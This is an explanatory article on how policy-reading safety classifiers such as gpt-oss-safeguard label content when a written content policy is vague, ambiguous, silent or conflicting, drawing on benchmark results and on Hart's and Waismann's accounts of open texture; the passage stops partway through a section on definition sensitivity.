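# How reasoning classifiers resolve gaps and vagueness in written content policies

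## How a reasoning classifier applies a written policy

A content policy is a set of written rules about what people may post on a platform, or what users may ask an AI system and what it may answer. A reasoning classifier automates part of moderation, the work of applying those rules to particular posts. It is a language model that takes a policy in plain language and a piece of content, reasons in text, and returns a label, usually "violates" or "does not violate".

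Policies rarely cover every case. A rule may not address a case, may be vague, or may depend on a fact that the post doesn't reveal. A human moderator can ask a colleague about such a case, but a classifier is usually set up to return a label anyway, so something other than the policy determines the label.

### Three designs

Developers traditionally build a classifier by collecting thousands of posts, labelling each one safe or unsafe under a policy, and training a model to separate the two groups. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy"; it learns whatever the unsafe examples have in common. It is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining.

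Guard models are trained specifically to detect unsafe or rule-breaking content, and many use a fixed list of harms such as violence or hate. The operator may learn which category a post fell into but cannot rewrite the categories. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, puts Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard in this group. These models do badly on rules outside their lists. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a test built on rules that users write themselves. The larger version raised no false alarms but caught only 2.25% of the violations.

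A policy-reading model takes the rules as an input alongside the post, so an operator can change the policy by editing a sentence. Papers disagree about which models belong in this group rather than with the fixed-list models. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) classifies ShieldGemma as adaptive, but *RePolicy* does not. A model can also accept a policy without following it. *SingGuard* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) warns that guard models often learn a shortcut from surface patterns to fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may not change their judgements.

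### One decision, step by step

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b (roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters). Both are fine-tuned versions of its general gpt-oss models, and anyone may download them.

The operator first writes the policy into the system message, the part of the input reserved for standing instructions. The documentation for Triton AI, a University of California San Diego service, gives a policy with one rule, which is that a request violates the policy if it asks for credentials or secret keys. The same message requires the model to return a short record, either "violation 0" with no category or "violation 1" with the category "secrets".

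The content goes into the user message. In the example, the content is a request to send the production API key, a password that lets one program use another.

Next the model generates its reasoning as text before the answer. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and can read all of this text, though OpenAI's model card advises against showing it to ordinary users.

The classifier outputs its label last. Here the rule plainly covers the request, so the correct label is "violation 1". The operator's software then determines what happens to the request.

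A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it. The label therefore depends on the policy, the content and the reasoning already written, as well as on what the model learned in training. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding matches with human experts' judgements on labelling tasks. If those experts habitually decided unclear cases in certain ways, the model would have learned those habits along with the rules.

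### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

To score a classifier, researchers compare its labels with a set of reference labels. Take 100 invented posts, 20 of which violate the policy according to a human moderator:

| | Moderator: violates | Moderator: does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: violates | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Classifier: does not violate | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

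Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of violations the classifier caught, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, and it is low if either is low.

Plain accuracy is higher, at 85%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 80% on the same posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Given the totals in the table, two labellers working at random would agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of the posts. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57 here and 0 for the program that never flags.

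A model's F1 score can hide whether it tends to miss violations or raise false alarms. When Calvi and colleagues trained an early version of Shieldstral on public data alone, it reached 90.8% precision and 46.0% recall on unfamiliar categories. Adding synthetic examples of closely related harms lowered precision to 75.9% and raised recall to 95.0%. F1 rose from 61.1% to 84.4%, but the model went from missing more than half the violations to raising many false alarms. In unclear cases, the type of error a model tends to make may matter more than its F1 score.

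### The scores and limits of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the technical report that came with the release, describes an internal test. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels matched the reference set under every policy. The 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%. The general models they are derived from scored about 32%, gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

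The score depends heavily on the number of policies, which the report does not give. A model that is right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right only 47% of the time. A model could therefore score 46.3% even if it reads each individual policy fairly well.

OpenAI reports F1 scores on two public datasets. Both model sizes scored 82.9% on its moderation set from 2022, slightly ahead of every other model compared. On ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly behind gpt-5-thinking at 81.0%. Both tests used OpenAI's own policies or adaptations of them, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle policies written by others.

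OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from the policy. The report doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that a large labelled set records how people decided borderline cases, which a page of rules does not. OpenAI also says the models need too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner then examines. According to the report, the reasoning text can also contain policy language that isn't in the operator's policy.

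### Later policy-reading models

Other developers soon adopted the design. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), published in February, describes NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, which accepts custom policies, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, which gives a verdict immediately and an explanation on request. In March, OpenAI supplemented its models with ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts.

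Ant Group's SingGuard, released in June, was trained on the same content paired with different policies, with the correct label recomputed for each policy so that memorising categories doesn't help. The SingGuard Team reports 74.15% accuracy on tests with changing rules, against 64.65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Operators can switch reasoning on or off in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 moderator. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) found an average F1 of 0.85 on custom policies either way, and they recommend reasoning for audits and policy review. AdaGuard, from September, judges records of an AI agent's actions and lists the rules the agent broke.

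Some of the newer models read a policy but write no reasoning. Mistral's Shieldstral, released in July, returns the probability that the answer to a single question is "yes". PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, scores several categories in one pass and is fast enough for live chat, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. Zentropi's CoPE-B answers with one binary token. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes open safety tools, added CoPE-B to its collection in May.

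These models are hard to compare because their results depend heavily on the test. Feng and colleagues report that DynaGuard-8B labels 80.1% of cases correctly on DynaBench, which its own makers built, but 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety, which is AdaGuard's benchmark. AdaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version scores 71.8% on DynaBench and 89.3% on AdaptiveSafety.

### How well models apply a clear policy

To judge how a model handles an unclear rule, we first need to know how often it misapplies a clear one. The easiest test comes from Calvi and colleagues, who wrote one short question for each of 90 categories of harm, then generated texts that fit the category and texts that fit only a neighbouring one. Neighbouring categories were designed not to overlap, so a description of a kidnapping should get a "no" to a question about physical violence. On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached an F1 of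 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%.

Real policies are longer, and their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is a benchmark built around this difficulty. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three increasingly hard policies, and the task is to name every rule the conversation breaks.

At level L0, the policy contains only rules. An average policy has 16, and the conversation violates five or six of them. Many of the others concern the same topic but do not apply. For example, in one conversation a start-up founder asks how to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The policy has 17 rules, and the chatbot breaks six. It does not break the rule against explaining how to re-identify anonymised voices.

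Level L1 adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter, for an average of 29 rules. Level L2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in the vocabulary of a fictional framework defined in the text, so that the classifier can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten general models, each at its highest reasoning effort, and five guard models that accept custom policies. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

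| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These percentages understate how well the models read rules. Zhang and colleagues also publish a disagreement rate, which is the number of rules a model wrongly named or omitted, divided by the number named by either the model or the reference answer. For GPT-5.5 at L0 the rate is 10.3%, or about 0.6 errors per conversation, which is a little under 4% of the 16 rules. The same rough calculation gives about 4% per rule at L1 and between 6% and 9% at L2. Much of GPT-5.5's fall from L0 to L1 may therefore come from having more rules to get wrong, whereas at L2 it reads each rule less accurately.

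The guard models have a different weakness. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b can apply a rule and its exception when they are presented together, but it usually fails to find and combine them in a long policy. When the testers gave it one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, its exact matches at L1 rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 mainly on the harder levels and made little difference at L0.

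At L0, models often erred by matching words, flagging a forbidden claim even when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. At L1, they often applied an exception because of one phrase when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. At L2, GPT-5.5 failed on a type of conditional rule that it had handled correctly at L1 in ordinary language. This fits the idea that models rely on familiar concepts when they read a policy, but the L2 policies are also longer and a different language model wrote them, so the comparison does not isolate that effect.

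The reference labels are imperfect too. Three language models voted on each one, and human experts then reviewed a random sample, removing the cases they disputed or found ambiguous. The experts agreed with the labels over 90% of the time. An error rate of 4% per rule is small enough that some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Without a human baseline, it is also unknown how trained moderators would score.

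Misreading is fairly uncommon when the policy is a single clear rule in familiar language. With a long policy full of exceptions, it is common enough that a surprising label may be a plain mistake, and so is weak evidence of how the model treats unclear rules. Good scores also need careful interpretation. Ponak points out in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a model can do well on a safety benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the rules, and then fail when custom rules depart from that judgement.

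When a rule is unclear, there may be no right answer to check the classifier's label against. For example, a user of the system with the one-rule credentials policy might ask for only the last four characters of the production key, or for a key that expired last year. The rule forbids requests for "secret keys" but doesn't define whether that includes partial or expired keys. The classifier must still answer 0 or 1, and because the rule's text permits either label, the text alone can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

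## The ways a policy can fail to settle a label

A case is underdetermined when the policy and the available facts permit more than one label, as with the request for part of a production key. Policies can fall short in several ways, and a remedy for one problem often does nothing for another. A second invented policy, the weapons policy, is short enough to show them all:

> Users may not promote dangerous weapons, such as guns, knives and explosives. Educational content is allowed.

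The policy does not settle the label for five of the six posts below, each for a different reason. It gives the review of the chef's knife a label, but arguably the wrong one.

| Post | Problem | What would settle the label |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for a grandfather's hunting rifle | Ambiguity: "promote" has two meanings | A definition of "promote" |
| An advert for pepper spray | Vagueness: "dangerous weapon" has borderline cases | A sharper line, which has borderline cases of its own |
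| An advert for body armour | Gap: no rule covers armour | A rule about armour, or about what silence means |
| A gun shop's safety lesson that ends in a discount code | Conflict: the ban and the allowance both apply | A statement of which one prevails |
| A photo of a rifle captioned "message me" | Missing facts: the user's purpose | More evidence |
| A review of a chef's knife | The text covers it, but the aim seems not to | An exception, if the drafters want one |

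Researchers use the terms for these failures inconsistently. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on real retail policies, treats vagueness and missing conditions as types of ambiguity. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for any disagreement about how a policy applies to cases. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark, uses "underdetermined" only for cases that lack context.

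Some apparent problems with a policy are actually labeling errors. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists 18 suspected ambiguities in the airline and retail policies of a test for AI agents. In 17, the policy was ambiguous or silent, and the official answer was one of several valid readings. In the remaining case, the official answer was wrong on any reading. So the first check is whether at least two labels each follow from a reasonable reading of the text.

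### Ambiguity and vagueness

A word or sentence is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Promote", for example, can mean praise or advertise. A user who writes that Grandad's rifle was the finest gun ever made is promoting a gun only in the first sense.

The test for ambiguity is to rewrite the rule once for each meaning. "Users may not praise dangerous weapons" forbids the post about the rifle, and "Users may not advertise dangerous weapons" does not. The two versions give clear but different labels, so the problem is ambiguity, and a definition would fix it. Learning more about the rifle or the grandfather would not help.

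Grammar can also make a policy ambiguous. *DRIP-R* describes coordination ambiguity, in which a modifier may apply to one item in a list or to several. If a policy banned "dangerous guns and knives", readers could disagree about whether it banned all knives or only dangerous ones.

A word is vague if it has clear cases and borderline cases with no sharp line between them. A reader can fully understand "dangerous weapon" and still hesitate over whether it includes pepper spray, which is made to hurt and disable people but rarely does lasting damage. Rewriting the rule doesn't help here, because the reader isn't choosing between two meanings.

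We can test for vagueness by arranging cases in a series of very small steps, which philosophers call a sorites series. For example, a series of sprays could run from a bottle of water, which is not a dangerous weapon, to a spray that blinds people permanently, which is. Each spray is one drop stronger than the last, and no single drop seems to turn a harmless spray into a dangerous weapon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives a version with car tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber cannot make it bald, but repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald.

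Some philosophers think a sharp boundary exists but we don't know where it is, while others think nothing settles the borderline cases. The moderator has the same problem either way, because examining the spray would not reveal a boundary.

Drafters can draw a sharper line, for instance by banning sprays with more than 1% of the active ingredient. This settles most cases but creates new doubtful ones, such as whether the limit applies to a gel or to a concentrate that the buyer dilutes at home. A sharp line also separates posts that are nearly alike. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes an automated system on the social network Bluesky that acts only when a classifier's score passes a fixed threshold. The system treats a post just below the threshold the same as one that scores 0.10.

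Disagreement among readers is evidence of vagueness but does not prove it. In the English case *Garner v Burr* (1951), Burr fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind a tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, neither the courts' disagreement nor the appeal judges' confidence shows whether the law had settled the question.

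### Gaps and conflicts

A policy has a gap if none of its rules covers a case and it has no default for uncovered cases. In the legal theorist Rodríguez's formal version, simplified from the work of Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, a case is a gap if the system of rules links it to none of the available solutions. For example, neither sentence of the weapons policy applies to an advert for body armour, because body armour is not a weapon in any ordinary sense and the advert is not educational content.

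Many readers would allow the advert anyway, on the principle that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. Legal theorists call this a closure rule. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that every legal system "negatively" permits any action that no norm prohibits, and so has no gaps. Navarro (2018), in *The Uncertain Limits of Law*, objects that this puts very different things in one class. Lawmakers have no interest in whether people move their little fingers, but they deliberately leave some private agreements to the people involved.

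For a content policy, the more important difference is between what the drafters chose to allow and what they never considered. The weapons policy may omit armour for either reason. A closure rule allows armour adverts in both cases, though drafters who had overlooked armour might have wanted to ban them. A children's site could use the opposite default, listing the products that advertisers may show and rejecting everything else. The weapons policy contains one prohibition and one permission, and it does not state which default applies to the rest.

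Software can in effect permit any content its rules don't cover, even if nobody wrote down that default. In the Bluesky study, a classifier gave some posts near-perfect scores for types of content that the automated system had no rule for, and the system took no action on them.

Dong and colleagues provide a way to detect gaps. They ask each reader whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Their example is a policy that forbids students to use AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. A reader may be unwilling to say yes to either question. A reader who assumes no default also answers no to both questions for the body armour advert.

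Two provisions conflict when both apply to a post, they require different labels, and the policy has no rule for which prevails. For example, a gun shop's post explains how to store a pistol safely and then offers 10% off a new one. The post is educational, which the policy allows, but it also advertises a gun, which the policy bans. Deleting one provision at a time confirms the conflict, because the post violates the policy without the allowance and complies without the ban. A priority rule such as "Educational content is allowed unless it offers a weapon for sale" would settle the label.

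How readers interpret a policy's words affects which problem they see. Someone who thinks a discount code stops a lesson from being educational will see only a vague word here, not a conflict.

Courts sometimes refuse to apply conflicting provisions. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites a 1995 decision in which the Utah Supreme Court called a statutory provision "entirely inoperable" because its commands were irreconcilable. A classifier that can answer only "violates" or "does not violate" cannot refuse to apply conflicting provisions.

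Dong and colleagues also turn the two answers into a score. A reader who thinks the policy permits the case and does not prohibit it counts as 1, one who thinks the reverse counts as 0, and one who answers yes to both or no to both counts as 0.5. If *m* is the average across readers, the disagreement score is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten people read the weapons policy. Five think it permits the pepper spray advert and five think it prohibits it, so *m* is 0.5 and the score is 1. For the body armour, all ten answer no twice, which gives the same *m* and score even though the readers agree completely. The formula can separate these two results because it splits the score into a part for differences between readers, which accounts for all of the pepper spray's score, and a part for indecision within each reader, which accounts for all of the armour's. Ten readers who answered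 yes twice for the gun shop's lesson would produce the same numbers as the armour, so telling a gap from a conflict requires the original answers.

### Missing facts

Sometimes the policy is clear, but the classifier lacks a fact that the label depends on. For example, a user who posts a photo of a rifle with the caption "message me" may be selling it, which would violate the weapons policy, or may want help identifying the model, which would not.

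A moderator can test for a missing fact by imagining that the user explains the caption, first one way and then the other. If each explanation produces a clear label, the problem is a missing fact, which is the only one of these problems that more evidence can solve. The pepper spray advert fails this test, because a moderator could know the spray's exact composition and the medical history of everyone it was used on and still not know whether to call it a dangerous weapon.

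Alchourrón and Bulygin made the same distinction in law, between gaps of knowledge (missing facts) and gaps of recognition (vagueness). Lawyers handle gaps of knowledge with presumptions, which are rules about what to assume when a fact is unknown. A content policy could include a presumption such as "Treat a photo of a gun as an offer to sell only if the post mentions a price or a sale". This would settle the label even if the user's intent remained unknown.

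*Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) objects that Alchourrón and Bulygin also treat vagueness as a kind of ignorance, which leaves them no good reason to separate gaps of knowledge from gaps of recognition. That may be a fair criticism, but the distinction is still useful in practice, because the user can fill a gap of knowledge by explaining the caption, while nobody can tell the moderator where "dangerous" begins.

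One post can raise several problems at once. If the caption turned out to invite people to admire the rifle, the ambiguity of "promote" would matter again. The tests therefore work best one at a time, with every other doubt treated as settled for the moment.

### When the text covers a case but the aim seems not to

Suppose the review of the chef's knife is enthusiastic and includes a link to buy it, so it promotes the knife in both senses. Read literally, the policy prohibits the review because it lists knives, but few people would expect a weapons policy to apply to kitchenware.

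Legal theorists call this an axiological gap, which occurs when the rules provide an answer that seems wrong because they ignore something that matters. Asking only what the words require distinguishes it from the other problems. If the answer is clear and the doubt is about whether to accept it, the objection is to the result rather than the wording. *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin* (2006) argues that such gaps depend on the values of whoever interprets the legal system, and so are not objective properties of it. Two moderators could agree on what the policy requires for the knife and still disagree about whether there is a problem.

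Readers might also disagree about what the policy's words mean. "Dangerous weapons, such as guns, knives and explosives" could cover all knives, or only knives made as weapons. The narrower reading allows the review, so the policy's text no longer conflicts with its aim. Anyone who chooses that reading because it gives a sensible result is already using the policy's aim to interpret its text.

### Hart and Waismann on open texture

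The best-known account of doubtful cases comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to communicate. Around the core is a "penumbra" of cases that share some features of the standard case and lack others.

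Hart wrote that in the penumbra, "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". The classifier here is a person, usually a judge. The decision can be rational, but it cannot be deduced from the rule, because the open question is whether the rule's words apply at all. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working truck mounted as a memorial. Schauer (2008) explains that this example challenged the idea that language alone fixes even the core.

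Hart developed the account in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he called this uncertainty at the edges of rules "open texture". An official facing a doubtful case can only ask whether it resembles the plain case closely enough in the relevant respects. People carry pepper spray to use against other people, as they do guns, but pepper spray seldom kills. The weapons policy does not specify whether the similar purpose or the lower risk of death matters more.

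The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945, before Hart used it, for what he called in German *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) credits the English name to William Kneale, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Hart applied the term to law, but Waismann's target, as Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, was verificationism, a theory that ties a statement's meaning to the possibility of verifying it conclusively.

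Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote Waismann's examples. In one, someone reports a cat next door, and the animal later grows to a gigantic size or revives after death. In another, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. The way people have used the words "cat" and "gold" doesn't settle whether they apply here, because nobody needed to provide for such cases.

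Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already apply it inconsistently, while "gold" may be precise in practice and still leave unforeseen cases open. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain that we know how to sharpen a vague word, for instance by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. We cannot do that for a doubt we have not foreseen.

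Hart's penumbra includes both kinds of case. Roller skates were familiar in 1958, so doubts about them are ordinary vagueness. "Gun" in the weapons policy is closer to Waismann's examples. It seemed precise until people began sharing computer files that cannot fire but let anyone with the right 3D printer make a working gun. Shapiro and Roberts list three ways speakers respond to such a surprise. They may decide the new case one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin a new term. Drafters have the same options, but only after the first such file has appeared.

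### Why a finite text leaves borderline cases

Waismann argues that a definition limits a concept only in the directions its writers have thought of, and there are always others. Hart adds that even a perfectly precise language would not solve the problem, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances (ignorance of fact) and have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee (indeterminacy of aim). For example, people who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than driving there, but not whether it matters more than children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. That question has not occurred to them, so they have no intention about it that better drafting could have expressed.

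Adding definitions does not remove all vagueness. A definition of "dangerous" might mention "serious injury", which also has borderline cases. Hart makes the same point about rules of interpretation, which are themselves stated in general words.

One objection to open texture is that science fixes the boundaries of some words. On this view, "gold" refers to the element with a particular atomic number, so chemists can determine whether a strange new sample is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for artefact words such as "car" and "chair". "Weapon" is also an artefact word, and science can't determine what counts as promoting a weapon.

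Ronald Dworkin made a different objection, that questions of legal rights almost always have a right answer, even in hard cases. If so, borderline cases may have right answers too. But in Dworkin's account, judges find those answers by reasoning about principles as well as the enacted words, so his objection does not show that the text alone is enough to settle them.

A harder objection is that some finite texts do settle every case. A computer can apply the rule "Remove every post that contains the letters g-u-n" without interpreting anything. But the rule also removes posts about gunpowder tea and misses adverts for pistols. Hart argues that rigid rules like this settle future cases "in the dark", including cases where the rule-makers would have wanted a different result. The claim must therefore be narrower than Waismann's examples suggest. No finite text can both settle every case in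 advance and give the result its drafters would want each time.

Adding detail to a policy can reduce ambiguity but may not eliminate it. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) examined 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit, a Reddit community whose moderators have refined its rules for more than a decade. A language model audited each decision under three versions of the rules, checking whether they could also support the opposite decision. It found 18.2% of decisions ambiguous with only the headings, 8.8% with brief descriptions and examples, and 7.4% with the full text, including exceptions and worked examples.

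Most of the improvement came from the first layer of detail, mainly in decisions to remove posts, where ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. O'Herlihy and Català explain that removing a post requires a rule that authorises it, while approving one requires only that no rule forbids it. Their audit relies on this closure rule, so a community with a different default might get different numbers.

The remaining 7.4% does not measure open texture alone. The auditor also tends to answer yes when a decision is plainly wrong, since the rules then support the opposite one. It judged 722 decisions, about 1.9% of the total, indefensible under the full text. In a separate sample from many communities, it answered yes for 86% to 90% of such decisions. At that rate, about 1.7 of the 7.4 percentage points would reflect bad decisions rather than unclear rules. Some of the rest may be the auditor's mistakes.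 The result fits Hart's view that detail reduces uncertainty without eliminating it, but one model's reading of one community's rules cannot show how much uncertainty must remain.

### Rules and standards

Some vagueness will remain, so drafters must decide how much to leave in on purpose. Legal writers contrast rules, which fix the criterion in advance, with standards, which name a value and leave its application for later. A speed limit is a rule, and a ban on careless driving is a standard. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that lawmakers use standards where behaviour is too varied for a single measurable criterion.

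The case for rules is strongest when many people must apply them quickly. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small policy-reading model, explains that platforms generally give front-line moderators black-and-white codes so that different reviewers reach the same label with as little personal judgement as possible. These codes grow long as drafters add edge cases, and they often tell moderators when to pass a post to someone more senior. Clear rules are also fairer to users, much as American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Unclear wording also predicts disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Paschal, who scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts and could tell fairly well which ones people would later contest.

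Standards handle unexpected cases better. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, defend its principle-based policies by arguing that flexible rules cover new situations without constant rewriting, and that very specific ones can create loopholes. If the weapons policy banned only "guns, knives and explosives", a seller could advertise crossbows. The words "dangerous weapons, such as" close that loophole, but they also make pepper spray a borderline case.

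There is less evidence for the political argument that vague wording helps people agree on a policy by postponing their disagreements. In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement rather than win over opponents. The finding is preliminary because language models, rather than human readers, rated how ambiguous each statement was, and Dong and colleagues had compared such ratings with human judgements in only one policy area.

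Hart suggests using a rule when one feature of a case nearly always outweighs everything else, and a standard otherwise. The law can forbid killing, with a few exceptions such as self-defence, because little else matters as much as a death. It can only require "reasonable care" of drivers, because the care they need to take varies with the situation. On this approach, the weapons policy might ban all offers to sell explosives but use a standard for knives, where the design, the buyer and the wording of the advert all matter.

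Hart's case for standards rests on the assumption that a court or agency will make the remaining choices, and that its decisions can guide later ones. O'Herlihy and Català likewise want to preserve the judgement of human moderators. A classifier that handles each post separately has no record of its earlier choices unless someone adds them to the policy. If drafters leave "dangerous" undefined so that moderators can use their judgement, and then give the policy to a classifier, the model makes that judgement instead.

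## The model's learned idea of harm

A model's prior is the idea of what is harmful or rule-breaking that it learned in training and applies when interpreting any policy. Before a language model is given the weapons policy, it has already been trained on many descriptions of weapons, adverts, and rules about both. If the policy doesn't specify whether "dangerous weapons" includes pepper spray, the prior may determine how the model classifies it.

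An operator can see a model's prior only in its behaviour, as a tendency to label certain content the same way under different policies. Researchers therefore study it by changing the policy and recording which labels change.

### Where the prior comes from

Much of the prior comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez point out in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) that this text includes millions of documents that discuss, define and illustrate toxicity. A model trained on them can tell an insult from a compliment before anyone gives it a policy.

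Safety training adds to this. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and give answers that human raters prefer, so it also learns the raters' sense of what is acceptable. Guard models then learn from content that people labelled under one policy. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), developers train and test the Llama Guard models within a single list of harms, which had six categories in an early version and thirteen in a later one.

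Casanova and colleagues could not tell how much each training stage contributes, because every model they tested was already fully trained. Separating their effects would require copies of the same model from before and after each stage.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran an experiment of this kind on three collections of political texts that people had labelled using a codebook, a written list of categories and their definitions. They moved every definition to a different category name. For example, if the definition of a march is moved to "rally", a model that follows the codebook labels a report of a march "rally", while one that relies on what it learned in training still labels it "march".

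The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on thousands of texts with the original labels and repeated the test. Both models kept the original label more often than before on all three collections, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Only one model became reliably better at following the moved definitions, on one collection and by 2.0 points.

### Why a high score can hide the prior

Suppose a moderator labels 100 adverts under the weapons policy. Ninety are easy cases, such as pistols, grenades, lamps and shoes. A model that ignored the policy and flagged whatever it had learned to associate with weapons would get all 90 right.

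The other ten are adverts for pepper spray and similar products. The policy permits either label for these, so the reference labels record the moderator's own choices. If the model's prior happens to agree with the moderator on seven of the ten, the model scores 97% without using the policy. No one could prove its other three labels wrong, because the policy permits those too.

Models can often match human labels when given little more than the name of a category. Casanova and colleagues gave nine models posts from five collections and asked whether each post was, for example, "toxic" or "hateful". Given only that word, the models agreed with the human labels 80.3% of the time on average. Adding each collection's own definition raised this to 82.0%.

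Models depend more on written definitions when the distinctions are finer. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on classifying political events from news reports. When the models only had to distinguish cooperation from conflict, their average F1 was 0.893 with category names alone and 0.914 with a detailed codebook. With 15 categories, the codebook raised the average from 0.457 to 0.633. Most moderation labels are also binary, so a high score is weak evidence that a classifier used the policy's details.

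Casanova and colleagues also found that models do better where their prior matches the definition. They asked each model to describe a concept such as toxicity in its own words, then measured how close the description was to each collection's official definition. Across 54 pairings of a model with a collection, closer descriptions went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62) after adjusting for differences in difficulty between collections. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the posts were not associated with higher accuracy. The finding is correlational, but it fits Ponak's warning about misleading benchmark scores.

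### Swapping the definition

A model may be able to repeat its instructions without using them. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) describes early tests in which a model had to match a definition, quoted word for word, to its label in the codebook. Small models did well, but finding a definition in a prompt is easier than applying it to a new text.

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had a model label the same texts twice, each time with a different published definition of the same concept, to test directly how it applies definitions. Definition sensitivity is the share of labels that changed, averaged over all pairs of rival definitions.

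A model's labels depend partly on wording, so some would change even if the new definition meant the same thing. The researchers therefore also paraphrased some definitions without changing their requirements. The paraphrase floor is the average share of labels that change between two wordings of the same definition.

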